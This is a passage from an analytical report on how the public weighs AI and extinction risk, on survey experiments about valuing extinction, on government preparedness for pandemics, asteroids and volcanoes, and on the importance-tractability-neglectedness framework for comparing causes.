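The news apparently led many people to think about AI more often without greatly changing what they thought of it. Shor said that the importance of AI to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. In January, his firm, Blue Rose Research (2026), had ranked AI 29th of the same number of issues, although it was already rising faster than any other. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, which could be sampling error.

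It is harder to tell whether the rise in salience lasted. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026) found that 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy and slightly ahead of the environment. At the end of October, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities.

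A rank of 11th of 16 cannot be compared with 22nd of 39, because a longer list usually contains more minor issues that are easy to outrank. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports Blue Rose polling in which AI outranked guns, climate change and abortion, but an issue can outrank those three and still be near the middle of a list of 39. Only a repeat of Shor's own question would show whether AI kept its September gain.

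The format of a salience question matters even more than the length of the list. Pew asked voters to rate each issue separately, so they could call any number "very important", and on average they chose about eight of the 16. In a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, only 6 per cent of voters listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents to that poll thought that humanity could go extinct but did not rank AI as an important issue.

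The figure is lower still when respondents aren't given a list. In November 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words. Forty-four per cent gave an answer about the economy, 1 per cent mentioned climate, and the share mentioning technology rounded to zero. The poll came ten months before Coxon resigned, so that share might be higher now. But people answering an open question tend to name whatever is already on their minds, and the share naming even a major issue can change quickly. The economy's share had been 30 per cent a month earlier.

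A poll that asks only for people's top concern would miss an existential risk that everyone ranked fifth. Polls that accept several answers are better at picking up such concerns. For AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), respondents could name up to five priorities for the government in their own words. About seven in ten mentioned at least one economic issue, but people also named healthcare, immigration and how well the federal government works.

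Even if voters ranked AI highly as an issue, that would not necessarily show concern about extinction. In Shor's polling, 80 per cent of voters thought AI would probably cause widespread job losses in the next five to ten years, more than thought it could threaten humanity. Pew Research Center found that 61 per cent of voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8 per cent like such leaders. Someone who calls AI very important to their vote may be worried about noise and higher electricity bills from a nearby data centre.

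### Extinction against schools and hospitals

Public support for reducing the risk of extinction in general also looks weaker when people have to rank it against other goals. In one of the studies in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 62.7 per cent of American participants agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In another, 251 Americans ranked it against seven other goals. On average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

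People disagreed strongly about extinction, which the average doesn't show. Their answers varied much more than for any other goal, and more than if they had assigned the eight ranks at random. This suggests that many people put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom, with relatively few in the middle.

Small changes in a survey can reverse the overall preference. In two experiments in early 2023, participants compared preventing extinction with five ordinary issues on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction. Participants given no special instructions or training averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. Participants in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have made extinction more vivid.

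Such results make it difficult to say that "the public" gives preventing extinction any particular priority. Many people may never have compared it with education until a researcher asked them to, so they have to form an opinion on the spot.

### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) based a series of experiments on Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, they asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. They used 80 per cent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible.

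Most people ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80 per cent dead as the second best and 100 per cent dead as the worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead, or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dead. They counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Only 23 per cent of the British participants and 19 per cent of the Americans chose it.

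Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider long-term consequences and a statement that humanity could recover from the loss of 80 per cent of people but would have no future after extinction. The last described a very long future, "better than today in every conceivable way", which humanity would enjoy unless everyone died.

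The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The British study had 1,251 participants and the American one had 855.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

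Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims. Killing 80 per cent of eight billion people causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only deaths will find the first difference four times as large as the second. When the scenario involves zebras or sterilisation, people feel less for individual victims, and more of them notice the loss of the species. That explanation is less secure for sterilisation, because the American result was not statistically significant.

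University of Oxford students gave similar answers. In the original version, 37 per cent found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 77 per cent in the version with the excellent future. The researchers also recruited 71 people who regarded existential risk as the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad even in the original version. This judgement may have led them to the cause, or they may have learned it from others who work on existential risk.

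The reminder alone accounts for about half of the total increase in Britain and slightly less in the United States, so many participants seem to have overlooked the future rather than judged it unimportant. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues therefore doubt that the original answers reflect people's considered views.

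However, participants who were reminded to think about the long term could guess what the researchers considered relevant, and some may have answered accordingly. Even after the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad. The version with the excellent future goes further by assuming that humanity will recover and that war, crime and depression will disappear. A person can accept that losing such a future would be uniquely bad but doubt that humanity will have one.

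The experiments alone don't explain low spending. Extinction does not have to be uniquely bad to deserve a larger budget, and more than 80 per cent of the British and American participants who saw the original version ranked it as the worst outcome. In a separate study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether funding work to prevent extinction was more or less important than funding areas such as education and healthcare. The average answer was 5.4 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant equally important.

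### Scope insensitivity

A well-known American survey from the early 1990s shows that concern can stay almost the same even when the number of victims is much larger. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each person saw only one of these numbers of birds, so nobody could compare them.

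*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports a survey in which 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be this century to become the very highest priority for governments and society. The median answer was 20 per cent. Among the half who first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, the median for extinction was 9.5 per cent.

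People learned nothing new about extinction from the city question, yet it halved their threshold. This is good evidence that the first answer was not a settled moral judgement. Even the lower figure shows little sensitivity to the number of deaths. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so if priority depended on expected deaths, even someone who demanded certainty for the city would accept a threshold of 1 in 8,000 for the world, or 0.0125 per cent. The median of 9.5 per cent is 760 times higher.

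A moral view that gives no weight to future generations cannot explain this result, because all eight billion victims are alive now. Some philosophers deny that harms to different people can be added up and might reject the calculation, but someone who held that view consistently would have no reason to halve the threshold after thinking about a city. Participants may also have taken "the very highest priority" to mean that everything else, including food and policing, must come second, in which case a high threshold could be sensible.

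Lower thresholds did not change people's priorities. Participants who had answered the city question favoured extinction prevention over ordinary issues by an average of 0.64 points, compared with 0.54 for the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance. So people do not seem to set priorities by comparing the probability of extinction with their stated threshold.

The same researchers also ran an experiment to teach people to multiply probability by harm. The 568 American participants either took a 10-to-15-minute course or went straight to the questions. After the course, 85 per cent solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers told them to apply the method to extinction. The trained group's threshold and priorities were about the same as the untrained group's. The main difference was in the median estimate of the probability of extinction, which was 5 per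 cent in the trained group and 12 per cent in the untrained group.

If people neglected extinction only because they didn't know how to calculate expected loss, the course should have made a difference. Perhaps participants could not apply a lesson about volcanoes to human extinction. They may also reject the method, for instance because they think society owes more to people suffering today than to people who might die in a future disaster. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine this preference closely. People do express some concern for the future. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

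The evidence that people are making a mistake is strongest where an irrelevant question changes their answers, as in the city example. It is much weaker where people merely give extinction less weight than Bostrom would, because a voter who puts poverty first may be making a moral choice rather than an error in arithmetic.

### What would people give up?

Some of the AI polls mention a trade-off. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. But the 53 per cent who expect AI to do them more harm than good would hardly see slower development as a sacrifice.

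Support for stopping AI also depends on the alternatives a poll offers. Politico's poll found that 48 per cent favoured a pause and 31 per cent favoured continuing. When Quinnipiac included slowing down among four options, 47 per cent chose it, and 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries.

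The 185 Americans surveyed in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* gave median answers of 2 per cent for the share of its income that the world spends on reducing extinction risk and 11 per cent for the share it should spend. Two per cent is more than $2 trillion a year, about a thousand times the targeted grants for AI safety and biosecurity in 2026.

It isn't clear what these respondents would want if they knew the true figure. They might still want 11 per cent, which is over $11 trillion a year, or they might want the world to spend about five times as much as it does now, which would be only $11 billion on the targeted definition. They also weren't told that the money would come from their own wages.

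Agreement with a slogan is even weaker evidence. In *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, 67.3 per cent of participants agreed that eliminating the possibility of nuclear war "at any price" should be everyone's highest priority, but they were not told what would have to be given up.

Economists prefer to infer willingness to pay from what people actually spend, for example on smoke alarms. They call this revealed willingness to pay. Studies of actual payments to reduce the risk of extinction are hard to find, probably because people can't buy such a reduction. Low donations are weak evidence of indifference, because safety from extinction is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they donate. Votes could be better evidence, but they combine dozens of issues and depend on whether voters reward politicians for preparing for disasters as well as for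 providing relief afterwards.

Researchers have also asked too little about trade-offs. ORI's *The End of the World*, a proposal for a study of public views on extinction and global catastrophe, calls the literature scanty. The study would measure how much action people think these risks need once they consider other global problems, such as unmet basic needs.

A pollster could ask a more precise question by offering people the terms of Shulman and Thornley's package. At its upper limit of $400 billion over ten years, the package would cost each American about $120 a year, and Shulman and Thornley assume it would cut each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by about 1 in 1,800. At $7 million per life, that reduction is worth about $3,900 before discounting, more than three times the total cost of $1,200, so people who value their safety as regulators assume should accept. The pollster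 could ask those who refuse whether they doubt the estimated benefit or simply have better uses for the money. Another group could be offered twice the reduction at various prices to test for scope insensitivity.

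## Do concern and warnings turn into preparation?

Pandemics are the best test of whether warnings lead to preparation, because governments received many warnings before COVID-19 and then the catastrophe came. By contrast, no asteroid has caused a major disaster in recorded history, but governments have spent money on that danger for decades. They have done much less about the worldwide effects of a very large volcanic eruption, which is far more likely than an asteroid disaster.

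### The warning of September 2019

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) came out about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first known cases of COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up the board in 2018 to check the world's readiness for epidemics. The board warned of a "very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It estimated that most countries could reach an acceptable level of readiness for $1 to $2 per person a year, or roughly $8 billion to $15 billion worldwide.

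The board found that governments had made much more progress in planning for health emergencies than in funding their plans. Fifty-nine countries had written national plans and 51 had worked out the cost, but none had fully funded one. Only a third of countries had the capacities that the International Health Regulations require. The G7 countries had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build these capacities, but had not checked whether they were keeping the promise.

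No government could have done much about this report in time. The board set a deadline of September 2020 for the first steps, which included a UN exercise simulating the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory pathogen. Earlier warnings are therefore a fairer test of whether warnings lead to preparation.

Estimates of the cost of preparedness also varied more widely than "$1 to $2". In 2016 an international commission called for $4.5 billion a year. In 2020, during the pandemic, the board raised its own figure to an extra $5 per person, or about $39 billion a year, according to the World Economic Forum's *5 urgent actions to stop future pandemics crushing the global economy* (2020). The highest estimate is nearly nine times the lowest, partly because they cover different things.

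The board compared the $39 billion a year with the $11 trillion that the response had already cost and a further $10 trillion in lost future earnings. Those losses would pay for more than 500 years of preparedness, but the comparison is fair only if preparedness would have prevented all of them. If such a pandemic happens once a century, as Shulman and Thornley roughly estimate, the expected loss is $210 billion a year, and spending $39 billion a year is worthwhile if it cuts that loss by about a fifth. A cut of that size seems achievable, although nobody has shown that it is.

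### Eleven panels and sixteen reports

The best-known evidence that governments ignored earlier warnings comes from *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. WHO appointed the panel in 2020 to review the world's response to the pandemic. The panel counted 16 reports with recommendations from at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and concluded that most of the recommendations were never implemented.

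*Building on the Past* (2021), a background paper by the staff of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, gives a more cautious account. The staff judged that governments and agencies had fully carried out only a minor part of the recommendations, but did not calculate a percentage. About half of the recommendations were so general ("strengthening WHO", for example) that it was hard to tell whether anyone had followed them. Of the 16 reviews the paper lists, four date from after the pandemic began and two from 2019. Governments had at least two years to act on the other ten, which makes their record less dramatic, though still poor.

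Some of the advice did lead to action. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, WHO created a new emergencies programme and a fund for responding to outbreaks within days. The staff found that the successful proposals followed a recent crisis, had political attention and new money, and did not need long negotiations. Proposals to change the International Health Regulations usually failed, since the previous revision had taken almost a decade. Governments seem to have chosen proposals that were easy to agree on, which were not necessarily the ones that would have helped most.

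Reforms that were adopted could still fail. The World Bank set up an insurance scheme to send poor countries money early in an outbreak, but made the conditions for a payout too strict, as the monitoring board pointed out in 2019. The scheme paid out about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in late April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

### The emergency and what followed

Governments spent trillions of dollars once people were dying of Covid-19, after failing to spend a dollar or two per person on preparedness. Scientists also worked fast, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. Earlier preparation helped, including years of research on the related MERS virus. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations had launched in 2017 to develop vaccines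 against epidemic diseases, had raised $750 million by mid-2019.

Even so, the pandemic caused about 5.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 10 million in 2021, according to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from past trends, so they include deaths from infections that no doctor recorded. Bulgaria had the highest rate, averaging about 521 a year per 100,000 people. Japan and New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected over the two years.

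Political interest faded after the COVID-19 emergency. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022, and by the end of 2024 donors had pledged about $3 billion to it, to be spent over several years. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed about $10 billion a year in extra international funding to prepare for pandemics. In January 2026 the United States left WHO, after years as its largest donor.

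Voters may be part of the reason. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, the main diplomatic achievement since COVID-19, does not yet bind anyone. WHO's member states adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. But they postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what vaccines, tests and treatments they will get in return. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they settle the annex. After a ninth round of talks in November 2026, negotiators reported significant progress and promised to finish by May 2027, according to Boursorama's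 *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. Three more rounds are due before then.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's last assessment, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), concludes that the world is not safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago, and that rising risk has offset the improvements. Development aid has fallen to levels last seen in 2009. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poor countries that needed them, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. An mpox vaccine already existed when the outbreak began, so the delay had little to do with inventing one.

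The board's overall verdict is harder to check because it weighs better laboratories and faster vaccine technology against less tangible things such as political division. The board, whose mandate ends this year, also wants governments to create a permanent monitoring body, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

### What the preparedness index predicted

In October 2019 NTI, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and placed the United States first and Britain second. Within a few months, the COVID-19 pandemic tested these scores against how countries handled a real outbreak, a check that few such indices get.

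Early in the pandemic, countries that scored higher on the index tended to have somewhat more deaths, not fewer. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reported a correlation of 0.31 between countries' index scores and their deaths per million up to July 2020. For scores from a separate evaluation that WHO coordinates, the correlation was 0.37. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies that looked at mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer and three found no clear link. One study is counted twice because its result reversed during the pandemic.

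But adding up studies this way is misleading because many of them used officially reported deaths. Rich countries test more people and record deaths more completely. They also have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed the old. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for these problems one at a time. Three hundred days after a country's first case, a 10 per cent higher preparedness score was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths. After a correction for uncounted deaths, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths, and after a further correction for age, with 10 per cent fewer. Only the last result was even borderline significant.

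The correlation between index scores and death rates also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger countries of the European Union and Britain it was 0.52 early in the pandemic, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, with higher scores now linked to lower death rates, as the index's creators would have hoped. The early figures partly reflected bad luck, because the virus probably reached the well-connected countries of western Europe first.

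The most favourable large study is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*. For each of 183 countries, they divided estimated excess deaths by the number the country would have had if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as American rates would imply. After allowing for national income, an index score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The 2019 scores gave almost the same result as the 2021 scores, which matters because only the 2019 scores came before the pandemic.

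But this result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. The link disappeared when they used estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead. All three sets of figures rely on modelling because many countries lack complete death records. Some of the researchers also worked for NTI, as the GHS Index website acknowledges, although they reported the unfavourable result themselves.

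Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided most of the modelling by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone, but splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect. The sample also leaves out most poor countries. Because the study used the 2021 scores, it was not strictly a test of a forecast.

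The pre-pandemic scores therefore seem to have predicted, at best, that richer and better-governed countries would do better. Among the index's items in Ledesma's study, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio. The correlation was only −0.23 for having a national plan for health emergencies and −0.12 for holding exercises, which could easily be chance. The United States had the highest overall score but ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries on deaths. The Independent Panel notes that the country scored zero on public confidence in government.

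Plans and exercises may still help despite these weak correlations, because the index could record that a country had them but not whether anyone acted on them. In 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic, and learned that the country could not cope with a severe one. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry later heard that officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations by June 2020. The government had also planned mainly for influenza. In its public risk register, it estimated that any other new infectious disease would kill up to 100 people.

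### Asteroids

Preparation for asteroids began with a search. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, and it reached the target slightly late, around 2010. In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding, by the end of 2020, 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide, which is large enough to devastate a region. Astronomers had found only about 40 per cent by the deadline, and the figure is still below half. NASA plans to launch a space telescope for the search in 2027, but even with it, reaching the target will take roughly another decade.

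Asteroid defence, the most successful programme against a global catastrophe, will miss a legal deadline by more than 15 years, but it has still achieved a great deal. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The mission, DART, cost about $325 million. It changed the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit, previously nearly 12 hours, by 33 minutes, when a change of 73 seconds would have counted as a success.

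The warning system has also been tested by a real asteroid. In December 2024 astronomers discovered one about 60 metres wide, and by February 2025 they put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at 3.1 per cent. The international warning network alerted governments, astronomers tracked the asteroid with telescopes around the world, and within about a week the new observations had nearly ruled out an impact.

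NASA's annual budget for this work rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014 and more than $250 million by the mid-2020s, much of it for the new telescope. It helped that a comet struck Jupiter in 1994 while astronomers watched, and that a small asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring about 1,500 people. But the danger is also unusually easy to prepare for, because one agency can do most of the work, the target is simple to state, and no country has to accept inspections or share vaccines. The reforms that succeeded after Ebola had also avoided difficult negotiations.

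### Volcanoes, and the ash cloud of 2010

In *Nature* in 2022, the volcanologist Michael Cassidy and the risk researcher Lara Mani argued that governments prepare too little for large volcanic eruptions compared with asteroid and comet impacts. Evidence from ice cores suggests a one in six chance this century of a magnitude 7 eruption, like that of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815. Tambora killed tens of thousands of people nearby, and its sulphur cooled the climate so much that harvests failed in Europe and North America the following year. Cassidy and Mani estimated that such eruptions are hundreds of times more likely than impacts with similar effects on the climate. Yet defence against impacts gets hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they found no comparable coordinated programme for large eruptions.

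Governments prepare for the local effects of volcanic eruptions. The US Geological Survey spends roughly $35 million a year on volcanic hazards, and Indonesia, Italy and Japan run their own observatories. In 1991, Filipino and American scientists forecast the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines well enough for the authorities to evacuate the area, which saved at least 5,000 people. But governments lack preparation for the wider effects, such as a plan for feeding grain-importing countries after a year of poor harvests. Monitoring also has large gaps. According to Cassidy and Mani, only 27 per cent of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby.

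A government can ignore a known hazard and then deal with it quickly, as Britain did with volcanic ash. Scientists had warned about eruptions in Iceland, and a government working group had covered volcanic hazards in a 2005 report, but the national risk register did not include these hazards. In April 2010, ash from Eyjafjallajökull closed much of Europe's airspace for six days, and airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights. The rules at the time required aircraft to avoid ash altogether because regulators and engine makers had never agreed on a safe concentration, but they then agreed on one within days.

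When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, had a larger eruption in May 2011, airlines cancelled only about 900 flights, although the eruption was also shorter and the winds were more favourable. In 2012 the government added volcanic ash to the register, along with a much more dangerous kind of eruption that releases poisonous gas for months, as Laki in Iceland did in 1783. Officials had therefore learned about more than the event they had just experienced, but learning from experience was tolerable in this case because the ash cloud killed nobody.

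### Spending per expected death

One way to test Cassidy and Mani's complaint is to divide annual spending on a hazard by the deaths expected from it each year. The US National Research Council estimated in 2010 that asteroids cause 91 expected deaths a year worldwide. Melanie Auker and colleagues counted about 279,000 deaths from volcanoes between 1600 and 2010, an average of 680 a year. Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2018 that influenza pandemics alone cause 720,000 expected deaths a year.

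Spending is harder to measure. The table uses NASA's budget for asteroids, the US Geological Survey's budget for volcanoes, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimate that $374 million of international aid went to pandemic preparedness in 2019. The last column repeats the calculation with different inputs.

| Hazard | Spending a year | Expected deaths a year | Spending per expected death | With other inputs |
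|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | $250 million | 91 | $2.7 million | $25,000 |
| Volcanoes | $35 million | 680 | $51,000 | $2,100 |
| Pandemics | $374 million | 720,000 | $520 | $125,000 |

With the first set of inputs, asteroids get about 50 times as much per expected death as volcanoes and 5,000 times as much as pandemics. With the second set, pandemics get the most and volcanoes the least.

For asteroids, the last column uses the top of Parson's range, 10,000 deaths a year, which is out of date because it doesn't account for what later searches found. The volcano figure is based on the assumption that an eruption like Tambora's would now kill 10 million people through famine. If such an eruption has a one in six chance of happening each century, this comes to about 17,000 deaths a year. Nobody knows whether 10 million is realistic. World trade could move food to where it was needed,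 or governments could ban exports and make the shortage worse.

The change for pandemics is the largest and the most reasonable. International aid is only a small part of what the world spends, since rich countries pay for their own laboratories, stockpiles and vaccine research. The last column uses a guess of $20 billion a year for the total. It also replaces the influenza estimate with about 160,000 deaths a year, the average if a pandemic as deadly as the first two years of COVID-19 happens once a century. How pandemics rank against volcanoes in these data depends mostly on which budgets are counted.

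The gap between asteroids and volcanoes is more certain. Even if the world spends ten times as much on volcanoes as the US Geological Survey does, the figure rises to about $515,000 per expected death, a fifth of the figure for asteroids, so Cassidy and Mani are probably right that volcanoes get less money relative to the danger. But the asteroid figure is high partly because the programme worked. As astronomers found the large asteroids, expected deaths fell, which raised the spending per expected death. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of human extinction, which is one reason to care about the largest asteroids, and it doesn't show how many deaths a further million dollars would prevent.

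### Which indicators tracked preparation?

Official attention was a poor guide to preparation for all three hazards. High-level panels wrote many reports about pandemics, but most countries still lacked basic capacities in 2019. UN documents seldom mention asteroids, the danger that governments have done most to remove. Public priorities would have been just as misleading. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, but hardly anyone votes on the issue.

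Legal obligations worked only slightly better. The International Health Regulations are binding, but two thirds of countries did not meet them. Congress also set NASA a binding asteroid target, which NASA missed, but the agency's supporters could cite the number when they asked for money.

Research on the hazard itself was a better sign of preparation than the general literature on catastrophe would suggest. Work on coronavirus proteins led to vaccines, although few of the scientists involved would have described their subject as global catastrophic risk. Because the specific subject of the research matters, volcanoes are a confusing case. There are plenty of volcanologists, but few study how to feed people after an eruption.

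Budgets tracked preparation best, especially when the money went towards a result outsiders could check. NASA can report what share of dangerous asteroids it has found, and the public can compare that with its goal of 90 per cent. Pandemic planners have had no equivalent, which is partly why the Global Health Security Index relied so much on whether plans and institutions existed. CEPI now has a similar goal, which is for the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, compared with 326 days for COVID-19. Governments could rehearse much of that process with a harmless virus and publish how long it took.

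## Does neglect mean that extra work would do more good?

If two problems are equally serious and hard, extra money usually does more good in the smaller field than in the more crowded one, because funders tend to pay for the best projects first. But some fields are small because nobody has found anything useful to do, and in others the first few million dollars achieve very little. A donor therefore needs to know why a problem is neglected as well as how neglected it is.

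### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many philanthropists compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving created this framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out a formal version, which calls the first two factors scale and solvability. Each factor is a ratio:

scale = good done / percentage of the problem solved

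solvability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollars

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value. Neglectedness matters in this formula because an extra $1 million is a 10 per cent increase for a field with $10 million but only 0.1 per cent for a field with $1 billion. Solvability resembles the effectiveness term in Jones's model, since both measure what a given percentage increase in spending achieves.

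To avoid multiplying very large and very small numbers, 80,000 Hours scores scale, neglectedness and solvability so that every two points represent a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. For example, a problem gets 14 for scale if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. It gets 4 for neglectedness if the world spends $1 billion a year on it, and 4 for solvability if doubling that spending would solve 1 per cent of it. The total of 22 implies that one extra worker lowers the risk by about one in a hundred million.

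80,000 Hours warns that such figures are extremely approximate. It is reasonably confident in a comparison only when two problems' scores differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference in marginal value. Some of its scores imply 10,000-fold differences, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

### The case for small fields

The formula is true by definition, so it can't show that neglected problems are better. That conclusion needs an assumption about how returns change as a field grows. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns are most likely logarithmic, which means that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. If *R* is the amount of resources, the share solved is then *k* ln *R* plus a constant, and the next dollar solves *k*/*R* of the problem. For a problem of scale *S*,

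marginal value = *S* × *k* / *R*.

If two fields are equal in scale and solvability, the next dollar does 100 times as much good in the one that receives $10 million a year as in the one that receives $1 billion.

Suppose that completely solving either of two problems would save a million lives, and that each doubling of the budget solves 1 per cent of the problem, saving 10,000 lives. The table shows how many lives a gift would save in each field. The last column covers a small field with start-up costs.

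| Gift | $10 million field | $1 billion field | $10 million field with start-up costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,375 | 14 | 0 |
| $90 million | 33,200 | 1,240 | 10,000 |

The small field's advantage is slightly below 100 to 1 for the $1 million gift but about 27 to 1 for the $90 million gift, because a large gift uses up the best opportunities before it is all spent. Reasoning that is sound for one donor's next grant can therefore lead a government to overestimate what it would gain by moving its whole budget.

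Logarithmic returns also imply that the next dollar does equal good in two equally solvable fields when their budgets are proportional to their scale. A contributor to the forum discussion *is ai safety still neglected* uses this rule to argue that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risk, it should get ten times the resources.

Coefficient Giving's budget for AI safety is more than six times its budget for biosecurity. Ord considers AI about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, so by this rule a donor who trusts his estimates should give the next dollar to biosecurity. By the superforecasters' median estimates, AI is 38 times as likely to cause extinction, which favors AI safety instead. This comparison assumes that the two problems are equally solvable and leaves out government spending, which is much larger for pandemics.

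### Start-up costs and all-or-nothing results

A field can be too small for extra money to do much good. saulius (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, reached this view after looking into little-known animal welfare problems, such as the treatment of fish sold as bait, where the lack of existing work had at first seemed an advantage. The first people to enter such a field have to build up knowledge from scratch, found organisations in which everyone is a beginner, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom saulius quotes, describes the result as an S-curve, in which returns rise while people work out how to contribute and fall later.

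The last column of the table shows a crude version of this, in which spending achieves nothing until the field reaches $50 million a year, and each doubling after that solves 1 per cent of the problem. A gift of $1 million then saves nobody in the small field and 14 people in the large one, so the ranking reverses. It reverses again for a donor with $90 million, who can pay the small field's start-up costs and save about eight times as many people there as in the large field. A small donor could get the same result by persuading others to give at the same time.

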